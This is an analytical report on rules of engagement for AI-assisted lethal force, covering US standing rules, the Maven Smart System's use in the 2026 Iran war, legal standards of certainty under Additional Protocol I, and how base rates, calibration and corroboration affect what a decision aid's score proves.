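# Rules of engagement for AI-assisted lethal force: imminence, evidence thresholds and acceptable error rates

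## Rules of engagement, decision aids and the two kinds of error

Nearly every modern military issues rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where, how and against whom its troops may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but they cannot permit what that law forbids. Over the past decade, armed forces have given their staffs machine-learning software that picks objects out of imagery, scores people, recommends targets and warns of attack. These decision aids inform the decision to use force but leave it to a person. The American rules, which predate most of this software, require soldiers to judge what a target is and how imminent a threat is. It is far from obvious how much a decision aid's output should count towards either judgement, or what error rate is acceptable.

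### Who issues the rules

The American system is the easiest to study because parts of it are public. *Rules of Engagement*, a 2020 handbook chapter for US Army lawyers, gives the official definition of the term as directives from "competent military authority" that set the circumstances and limits under which US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement". The foundation is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves. The current edition took effect on 13 June 2005, after earlier ones in 1994 and 2000, and Military.com's *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* still described it in March 2026 as the backbone of US practice. The full document is classified SECRET, but outsiders can read the part on self-defence, with its key definitions, and the part on how staffs draft rules. The guidance on air, land, maritime and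 space operations is not public.

Standing rules are generic, so commanders adapt them, mainly at the combatant command, the four-star headquarters responsible for a theatre (Central Command, for instance, runs operations in the Middle East). They do this through "supplemental measures". Those that only the President, the Secretary or the combatant commander can approve mostly permit a weapon or tactic that would otherwise be off limits. Those available to lower commanders can only add restrictions, and a commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary.

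Above brigade level, the rules of engagement are a classified appendix to the operations order. Lawyers, planners and often weapons experts draft it together, and the commander approves it. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* cites Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine subordinate levels at which commanders amplify the standing rules. At the lowest level, the rules are on a pocket card like the one ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003.

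Rules of engagement must at least comply with the law. The mission and national policy determine the rest, and policy can change quickly. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal tightened the standards for air-to-ground fire in Afghanistan to protect civilians. On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Because the wartime rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the promise changed them.

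### Status and conduct

A soldier may use lethal force on either of two grounds. The first is the target's status as a military objective, meaning a person or object that the law of armed conflict allows to be attacked. For people, the United States applies this ground by declaring a force hostile. Once the proper authority has done so, US units may engage the force's members without waiting for a threatening act, and the basis for engagement, in the handbook's words, "shifts from conduct to status". Members who surrender, or who can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness, remain protected from attack.

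US forces may also use force against anyone whose conduct amounts to a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against other people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force that impedes the mission. "Imminent" here "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", which is looser than its ordinary meaning. US forces at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on the facts they know at the time.

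Force based on a target's status depends mainly on identification, for which the US operational standard is "positive identification", or reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate one. Force based on a target's conduct depends mainly on imminence, so a sentry under attack does not need to know who the attacker is. Commanders also have less room to restrict force used in response to conduct. Supplemental measures can place conditions on planned attacks, but they never remove a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. A commander may, however, limit self-defence by individual members.

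Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a car drives towards a military checkpoint and does not slow down when soldiers signal it to stop. The driver may have a bomb or bad brakes, or may not have understood the signal. The soldiers know nothing about the driver's status and have seconds to interpret the driver's conduct.

In the second case, a building is on a list of planned targets because an intelligence file records it as a barracks. Nobody inside is threatening anyone. The staff have days to decide, because the US cycle for planned air strikes allows a notional 72 hours from guidance to execution (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). They have to establish whether the building is still a barracks. The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab has made this question notorious.

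A case that starts under one route can move to the other, and software makes this more likely. Suppose a camera at the checkpoint matches the driver's face to a list of members of a declared hostile force. The soldiers could then fire on the basis of the driver's status, even if the car was approaching carefully. An aid that scores people can change which rule applies, as well as how quickly someone applies it.

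### What decision aids do

Decision support is older than machine learning. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a fixed formula, so the same input always gives the same answer. Newer aids extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output.

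Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sort the functions into describing, predicting and recommending. A single product may do one of these or several. In practice five jobs matter for rules of engagement:

- **Detecting objects.** The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships among the things that US Army algorithms find in satellite images.
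- **Scoring people.** Israel's Lavender system at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to a press report that Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reproduces.
- **Recommending targets.** Israel's Gospel system proposes targets for strikes in Gaza.
- **Warning of attack.** The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, as Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, relates in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).
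- **Estimating civilian harm.** Some commentators think that software could improve forecasts of collateral damage, for example by mapping critical infrastructure. This is more a proposal than a record of results.

Unlike all of these, an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force with no further human step once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun describe the practical difference in terms of risk. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders draw a similar line between AI "supporting" the steps from finding a target to striking it and AI "controlling" them.

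The line between decision aids and autonomous weapons is not firm, because the same hardware can be either, depending on its setting. In the Patriot air defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, while in auto-fire mode the system engages by itself. Rules of engagement help determine which mode is used. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Nadibaidze and her co-authors caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

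### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented aid of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The software company Palantir is the main contractor. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe how the system works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents, and Maven puts them all on one map.

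Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a detection and compare the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Analysts can also use large language models, reportedly Anthropic's Claude during the opening campaign in Iran, to ask questions in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

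*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired. Maven carries each request up the chain of command and sends fire orders to the guns only after a person approves. The rules of engagement apply at the filtering step, and nothing in the public descriptions suggests that Maven performs that step alone.

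It makes targeting much faster. In the exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders wanted to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. Mande and Allen write that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the comparison with 2003 is about efficiency, and the exercises used live rounds against practice targets. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

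Maven's heaviest known use has been in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the count had passed 5,500 by 11 March (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an 8 April White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

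There is no public total for the months since. In July the US military announced a 13th consecutive night of strikes (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*). That month Cooper reportedly warned Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). According to US officials cited by NBC News, by November the two sides were trading attacks almost daily and the Pentagon was not disclosing most of its own (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*).

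The 13,000 figure does not show how many targets Maven proposed. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. But Cooper named no particular system when he praised AI tools, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) judged it unclear how, and how far, US forces were using Maven. The figures that matter most for an error rate are not public: how many proposals the software made, how many of those were rejected by people, and how many of the rest were wrong.

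### False positives and missed threats

A decision aid can make two kinds of error. It can flag a protected person or object as a target (a false positive) or fail to flag a real threat (a missed threat). Most aids produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the software raises a flag. A higher cut-off means fewer false positives but more missed threats.

A hypothetical decision aid examines 1,000 vehicles in satellite images, of which 100 are missile launchers and 900 are ordinary lorries. It scores each vehicle from 0 to 100. Launchers average 70 and lorries average 40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The curves overlap because some lorries look like launchers and some launchers sit under netting.

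| Cut-off | False positives (of 900 lorries) | Missed threats (of 100 launchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 227 | 9 |
| 60 | 82 | 25 |
| 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 80 | 3 | 75 |

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. The false positive rate is the share of lorries that score at or above the cut-off, and the miss rate is the share of launchers that score below it. Raising the cut-off can never increase the false positive rate or reduce the miss rate. Reducing both errors at once requires moving the curves further apart, which takes a better sensor, a better model or more information about each vehicle. The curves can also move closer together. Soldiers in the Maven exercises noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and developers had to improve it. Until they do, an unchanged cut-off gives a different mix of errors from the one the staff expected.

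Human review catches false alarms more easily than missed targets. An analyst who checks every flag may notice that the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher. But the launcher that scored 45 never gets a yellow box, so the analyst may have no reason to look at that part of the image. This matters less at the checkpoint, where the soldiers can see the car whether or not an aid has flagged it.

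The consequences of each error also differ between the two cases. At the checkpoint, a missed threat can kill the soldiers within seconds and a false positive can kill a family in a car, so no setting is safe for everybody. With the building, a missed threat usually means that a barracks survives until someone looks again, while a false positive kills whoever is inside. That is a reason to require a much higher score for putting a building on the target list than for warning a sentry. Mobile launchers are difficult because they share features of both cases. They belong on a target list, but they may fire or drive away before anyone has finished checking.

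## How sure the law requires an attacker to be

The law governs how sure a person must be before attacking what a decision aid has flagged. The main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), gives no figure, but three of its rules are relevant. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian. Article 52(3) requires an attacker in doubt to presume that houses, schools, places of worship and other normally civilian objects are not being used for military action. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

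### What the drafters left open

Taken literally, the first two rules would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject that reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* because armed forces have always attacked some targets despite doubt. They consider it an open question how much doubt makes an attack unlawful.

The states that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 considered two proposals on how sure an attacker must be, but adopted neither. Australia proposed that a person should count as a civilian until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Delegates also argued over an exception for objects in "contact zones", where the security of troops might require one. Its supporters warned that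 soldiers would not respect a presumption that put them at risk, but the final text contains no such exception.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a similar history for the duty to verify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the drafts, offered two versions. One required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives, and the other to take all reasonable steps to do so. Britain objected that "ensure" implied an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and the delegates settled on "everything feasible". The ICRC favoured flexible wording because each state would have to adapt the rule to the organisation of its forces and the kind of troops involved. The vagueness of Article 57 was therefore deliberate. For Articles 50 and 52, the records show only that the delegates disagreed and left the degree of doubt unsettled.

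The minimum requirement is less disputed. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference and wrote a respected commentary on the Protocol, hold that an attacker must act honestly on the available information and not on "mere speculation". Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to this view.

### How states and experts read the rules

Under the British military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information from all sources. A proviso adds that this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops or to preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement when it ratified the Protocol. Because of the proviso, a patrol in danger might lawfully fire on a man when a patrol in safety, with the same evidence, could not.

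Sari's survey finds that, among other states, Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol sets the strictest standard, requiring planners to call for more information if they have even slight doubt. Most writers consider this unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

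The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who join in the fighting is more flexible. It requires "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", which include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Under this standard, staff with days to study a building must be more certain than a soldier with seconds to assess a car.

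Under an expert manual on air and missile warfare, also from 2009, doubt bars an attack if it would cause "a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances" to hold back. This is a version of the reasonable commander standard, which is used throughout the law of targeting. A court applying it judges the attack as a competent officer would have in the attacker's position, with the information available at the time. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, for example, the appeal judges considered whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was in military use. The standard keeps judges from punishing honest and careful mistakes, but it gives little guidance to an officer who wants to know in advance whether 70% certainty is enough.

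The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts most of the provisions as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The rules on doubt were an exception. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained "no legal presumption of civilian status", according to the legal site Lawfare. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, and the Department of Defense calls this a legal duty. The opening post of the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series from a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, welcomed the change and noted that experts had called the old position a "clear error".

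Under the revision, military lawyers must tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but cannot tell them how much certainty overcomes the presumption. A later contributor to the Lieber Institute series, who had advised commanders under the old guidance, objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting. Sari still classes the American test as one of honest belief in good faith. The manual does state that being a man of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

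### Positive identification as policy

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the American standard of positive identification, which requires "reasonable certainty", is a policy rather than an answer to the question the treaty left open. US forces adopted it for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, as a practical way to make soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians. Pilots in the 1991 Gulf War had been under a similar instruction not to release a weapon at a target they could not positively identify.

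Rules of engagement often use "positive identification" to set a stricter requirement than the law does, and the "near certainty" standard of 2013 was stricter still. Commanders can impose such requirements for political or humanitarian reasons without believing that the law compels them. Schmitt and Schauss therefore conclude that the popularity of positive identification among the United States and its allies does not show that the law requires any specific level of certainty. They also dislike the word "positive" because, in their experience of teaching US and allied forces, it leads people to imagine a fixed legal threshold.

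The French position complicates this slightly because France's law-of-war manual includes positive identification, with the same wording about reasonable certainty. A manual is better evidence of a legal view than a pocket card, though one state's manual does not bind other states.

Policy can also require less than the law. Sari cites the researcher Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source may sometimes be enough for a formal positive identification, even though it does not show that the object is a lawful target. An officer who follows that procedure complies with the rules of engagement but may still break the law.

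### Corn's tiers and Haque's levels

Two American law professors have tried to say more precisely where the minimum lies. Schmitt and Schauss summarise both proposals before offering their own.

Geoffrey Corn borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. American courts require more evidence from the police for greater intrusions, so an officer needs less evidence to stop someone briefly in the street than to arrest them. Corn instead ties the evidence required to the consequences of a mistaken attack. He sets out four tiers, each using a standard that American lawyers already know.

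| Proposed target | Required standard | Usual meaning in American law |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops and equipment, especially in conventional fighting | Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, which can fall well short of even odds |
| Objects that normally serve civilian purposes | Probable cause | A fair probability, which need not exceed even odds |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance | More likely than not |
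| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Clear and convincing | Highly probable |

The third row covers civilians who lose their protection while they take part in the fighting. The ranking is sensible because a tank is harder to mistake than a man digging beside a road, who may be planting a bomb or mending a drain. But the second row is troubling because, if probable cause keeps its American meaning, an attacker could lawfully bomb a house that is more likely than not civilian. Such an attack would fail the Norwegian test, and allowing it fits badly with Article 52(3), which lists houses among the objects an attacker must presume to be civilian.

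Adil Haque argues from moral philosophy that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may then kill an innocent person. He concludes that an attacker always needs at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. For the belief to be reasonable, the evidence for it must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the military value of the target falls.

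Haque illustrates the three levels with a soldier who sees three armed men:

- **Reasonably convinced.** If the men pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier may attack only if reasonably convinced that they are insurgents.
- **Reasonably confident.** If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, reasonable confidence that they will do so is enough.
- **Reasonable belief.** If they seem about to attack a substantially larger number, the soldier may act on a reasonable belief.

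By the same logic, a reasonable belief might justify attacking an insurgent leader when the attacker cannot wait for better evidence. Attacking a member of the group who does only minor administrative work might require near-certainty.

Schmitt and Schauss object that a fixed threshold neither matches how armed forces decide nor strikes the balance between military necessity and humanity on which the law rests. They argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises, and they express this in a formula that weighs the expected gain against the expected harm of a mistake. Disrupting an enemy's command during a battle could justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, while the same doubt might rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. They consider this approach closer to existing law than Corn's tiers or Haque's philosophy.

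Schmitt and Schauss are right that most official tests vary with the circumstances, and Sari agrees that the search for a single threshold is misconceived. But Norway does set a threshold, "more likely than not", which does not fall when the target is valuable. A weak point in Schmitt and Schauss's legal argument is their analogy with the rule of proportionality, which lets an attacker weigh military advantage against incidental harm to civilians. That rule applies once the target is a military objective. Articles 50 and 52 deal with whether it is one, and nothing in their wording allows more doubt because a strike would be useful. The certainty Haque requires also varies with the target's value, but he always requires at least a belief that the evidence supports. Schmitt and Schauss set only one firm minimum, the ban on speculation, and decline to say how much more certainty an attacker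 needs.

### Whether a commander must use an available aid

Nearly all of these tests depend on the information the attacker has or could obtain, and a decision aid can change both. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes an individual planner's duties from the state's. The planner must gather information that is "reasonably available". If bad supply management left the unit with a blurry video feed, and a sharper one would have shown civilians at the site, the planner has not broken the law unless a reasonable commander would have thought the feed too vague to use. A commander in the field also need not reinvestigate every person whom an intelligence service has identified as a senior militant.

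The state has a wider duty under Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Margulies reads this as covering logistics, training and access to technology, including AI. In his view, the duty is already binding law, but it requires only good faith and varies with a state's resources.

The American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 shows how much a simple database can matter, even without machine learning. The aircraft took off in a hurry without the electronic list of protected sites, which included the hospital's coordinates. The crew attacked the hospital after mistaking it for a different building that held Taliban fighters, and killed more than 40 people. Investigators later recommended loading such lists in advance.

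Margulies acknowledges Schmitt's earlier argument that the law does not oblige states to use precision-guided weapons, because resources differ and shortages are inevitable in war. By the same reasoning, the law would not oblige every army to buy a decision aid. The position is different once a headquarters has one. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Under the ICRC's 2009 test, too, a commander must be more certain if a tool makes more certainty reasonably achievable.

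Having an AI aid probably raises what a reasonable commander must check, provided that the aid's record is good enough to make its output worth consulting. A warning from the aid that a building may be a school creates a doubt that the commander has to resolve, but a flag that marks the building as a barracks does not remove doubts that other evidence has raised.

Networks make it harder for attackers to claim they lacked information. According to New York Times reporting that Margulies cites, the team behind a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria worked from standard-definition video while an operations centre in Qatar had high-definition footage of the same site. That footage showed a few armed men near a large group of women and children. An Army review found no violation of the law and disputed parts of the reporting. If both feeds had been on one shared map, as with the Maven Smart System,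 the team would have found it much harder to argue that the high-definition footage was not reasonably available.

More checking takes time, though, and speed is the main attraction of these systems. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) treats a precaution as feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. For example, giving reviewers longer with each proposed target saves civilians but reduces the number of targets that a given staff can process.

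Margulies states a narrower rule for choosing between modes of attack, under which a precaution that reduces the military advantage is not feasible. He does not apply this rule to verification, and it would work poorly there. Nearly every check slows an attack at least a little, so an attacker could use the rule to excuse almost any failure to check. Wolf's balance avoids that result, but it leaves the attacker to put a value on both sides.

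### Whether numbers make the standard objective

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects software to change the standard. The reasonable commander standard leaves much to personal judgement, whereas software needs parameters. To program the rule on doubt, an armed force would have to decide what level of certainty counts as the absence of doubt. Vestner offers 80% as an illustration and accepts that the figure could vary with the situation, the target and the likely collateral damage. It could never be lower than 50%, because then the uncertainty would exceed the certainty. Feasibility could also be defined numerically, so that a precaution with less than, say, a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm might not count as feasible if it brought a serious military disadvantage.

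Vestner thinks these habits would spread to decisions that people make without software, because it is simpler for an organisation to use one set of definitions. Allies who share their procedures might converge on common figures. Vestner concedes that states benefit from vague rules and may prefer to keep them. Human Rights Watch and others have argued that the rules of targeting cannot be turned into numbers.

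The prediction is most convincing for systems whose threshold determines whether an attack happens. A decision aid needs a cut-off for raising flags, but its owner can leave the evidence threshold for attacking to the commander and never write it down. If a force does adopt a figure, it is only as objective as the choice behind it, and the law gives no reason to prefer either 80% or 70%. The 50% minimum is also contested. It matches Norway's test, but Corn's two lowest tiers can be met below 50%, and Schmitt and Schauss give no minimum probability.

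A numerical threshold could still make an officer's decisions easier to review, even if the law stayed as vague as before. If a headquarters had a written threshold of 80% confidence and an officer approved a strike at 55%, investigators could ask why the officer departed from it. At present they mostly have the officer's account of what seemed reasonable.

### Whether an aid can verify a target

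Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the target, assesses how reliable it is, and decides whether the target legally qualifies as a military objective. In the fourth step, which Sari calls individuation, the attacker must confirm that the person or object about to come under fire is the target already assessed. The analysis concerns autonomous weapons, but the duty is the same when a person decides with a machine's help.

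AI tools are best at gathering information. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another, and software that combines video, radar and intercepts can help to provide them. But a commander who sees only a single final score may not realize that most of the evidence came from one telephone.

Someone has to examine the sources independently of the model's score, because a model trained on old or planted data can give a high score with no sign that anything is wrong. The US manual's first example of a feasible precaution is a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target, and the air warfare manual tells attackers to allow for enemy disinformation.

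People mostly make the legal decision before the software runs. Wolf sees few signs that states intend to let software aids decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the staff decide that missile launchers are military objectives, and the software only sorts the vehicles. Sari points out that classing launchers as lawful targets does not settle whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or a lorry, and Article 57 concerns that particular vehicle.

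When Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appealed against his conviction over the siege of Sarajevo, international judges also required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case. They refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. Attackers could therefore use a map of areas of dense enemy activity to decide where to search, but not to verify that a particular house was a military target.

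Individuation can fail even if every earlier step was correct. Wolf gives the example of NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers had mistaken for another building. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also require the attacker to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved target list, so a match that an aid made last week is not enough on its own.

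An aid's output can therefore contribute to verification without completing it. Sari finds that no single stage of NATO's procedures fulfils the duty to verify, and that verification is complete only with positive identification immediately before the attack.

Much of the debate about filling the gap concerns how much time the human reviewer has and how much the reviewer trusts the machine. Wolf argues that the duty begins earlier, with choices about the aid itself, the first being whether to use one. If a slower, purely human method produces fewer false positives, choosing it is a precaution, although Wolf sees no reason why software must always be less accurate.

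Some aids look for the fact that makes a target lawful, such as a person carrying munitions for an armed group. Others, reportedly including Lavender, rely on proxies, which are features that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is usually a very good proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, an aid may combine many weak proxies, and its developers then have to show that the combination matches the legal category closely enough.

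For this reason Wolf treats measuring the error rate as a precaution in its own right. Suppose a more complex set of features would halve the errors but take longer to compute. If two in ten flagged people are civilians, the change would spare one civilian for every ten people flagged. If only one in 100 is a civilian, the change would spare one for every 200, and the delay might not be worth it. A force that has not measured the rate cannot weigh the civilians spared against the delay, so it has no sound basis for calling the improvement infeasible.

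Wolf's figures describe errors among the cases that an aid flags, which is also what matters for a test such as Norway's. In the vehicle example, a cut-off of 60 flags 157 vehicles, of which 82 are lorries, so a flag alone would not show that a vehicle was more likely than not to be a launcher. At a cut-off of 80, only 3 of the 28 flagged vehicles are lorries, but the aid misses three-quarters of the launchers. A commander who finds it unacceptable to miss that many can keep the lower cut-off and look for evidence that the software did not use. Wolf recommends adding features that a human can check, because a reviewer who sees only the machine's own data will struggle to retrace a judgement built from many weak signals.

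## What a machine's score proves

Under Norway's test, an attacker must find it more likely than not that a target is lawful. Many decision aids put a percentage, called a confidence score, beside each object they detect. This score usually shouldn't be compared directly with the legal standard, because it measures how closely the object matches patterns in the model's training data. In the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the researcher Arthur Holland Michel calls such scores "an imperfect metric" of whether a prediction is true in the case at hand. How much a score proves depends heavily on what the staff are searching through and what other evidence they have.

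### Calibration

A score is calibrated if about 90% of all cases scored 90% turn out to be correct. To check this, staff need a record of past scores and what each object really was, which is hard to compile in a war. Without one, a score of 90 may only mean that the model ranks this object above another that scored 80.

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 100 were missile launchers, which averaged 70 points, and 900 were lorries, which averaged 40. A vehicle that scores 70 has a 45% chance of being a launcher, because lorries are nine times as common and some of them score highly. Someone who sees the score may misread it as a 70% chance. The table gives the chance for four scores, both in this area and in one where only 2% of the vehicles are launchers.

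| Score | Chance of a launcher where 10% of vehicles are launchers | Chance of a launcher where 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18% | 4% |
| 70 | 45% | 13% |
| 80 | 76% | 36% |
| 90 | 92% | 68% |

The staff could calibrate the aid for the original area by replacing each raw score with the percentage in the middle column. In the other area those percentages would be far too high, even though the sensor, the model and the vehicles' appearance are the same. An aid that passes a calibration test in one area can therefore mislead its users in another.

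### Narrow labels and unfamiliar terrain

Even a well-calibrated score may give the probability of something other than what an attacker has to establish. A model may correctly classify an object as a truck when the attacker needs to know whether it is a military truck. If 60% of the trucks on a road belong to the enemy's army, a calibrated score of 95% for "truck" supports only a 57% probability that the object is a military truck.

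Holland Michel distinguishes features that a sensor can measure, such as size and speed, from what those features mean, which software can infer only through assumptions. Software can count the calls between two phones, for example, but inferring that the callers belong to the same organisation means assuming that calls are a sign of membership and that each phone has a single user. Even when the label "soldier" is correct, attacking that person is unlawful if they are too badly wounded to fight.

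Scores also become unreliable when conditions differ from those in the training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this brittleness and say performance can drop sharply after changes a person would expect to be irrelevant. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also warn that developers who keep tuning a model for one test environment can make it worse in others, including some that the training data covered.

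Holland Michel cites a 2021 Defense One report on a US Air Force targeting aid that supposedly had a 90% success rate but whose real rate was closer to 25%. Even subtle differences in how a force collects its data can produce errors like this. A model can keep giving high scores in unfamiliar conditions, so its users may get no warning that anything has changed.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a flag should change the odds that someone is a target:

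**odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the flag come from the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the aid examines. The likelihood ratio is the share of real targets that the aid flags, divided by the share of non-targets that it flags. If an aid flags 90% of real targets and 10% of non-targets, the ratio is 9.

Suppose a drone films 100 men leaving a firing position, and half of them are fighters, so the odds that any one man is a fighter are 1 to 1. If the machine flags a man, the odds rise to 9 to 1, which means flags are right 90% of the time.

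If the staff run the same aid over a town of 10,000 people, 2% of whom are fighters, the odds that a given resident is a fighter start at 1 to 49. A flag raises them only to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. A head count gives the same answer. The aid flags 180 of the 200 fighters and 980 of the 9,800 other residents, so only 180 of its 1,160 flags are correct.

This aid classifies nine in ten people correctly in both places, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate in either. For 90% of its flags in the town to be right, it would have to still find 90% of the fighters while flagging only about 0.2% of the other residents, roughly one-fiftieth of the current rate.

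Anyone who reads the 90% as the chance that a flag is right has in effect assumed that half the candidates are targets. Nobody in a war knows the base rate exactly, but even a rough estimate is often enough to rule that assumption out. If the staff thought that between 1% and 4% of the town's residents were fighters, a flag would be right between 8% and 27% of the time, and a flag alone would not pass Norway's test anywhere in that range.

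### Corroboration

More evidence can make up for a low base rate. Suppose a second source, which also flags 90% of real targets and 10% of everyone else, flags the same resident of the town. The odds that the resident is a real target rise from 9:49 to 81:49, and the probability from about 16% to about 62%. A flag from a third, equally accurate source would raise it to 94%.

This works only if the sources are independent, meaning that civilians wrongly flagged by one source are no more likely than other civilians to be wrongly flagged by the next. If the second source repeats the first, or runs the same data through another program that makes the same mistakes, it will flag the same person whether the first flag was right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 16%.

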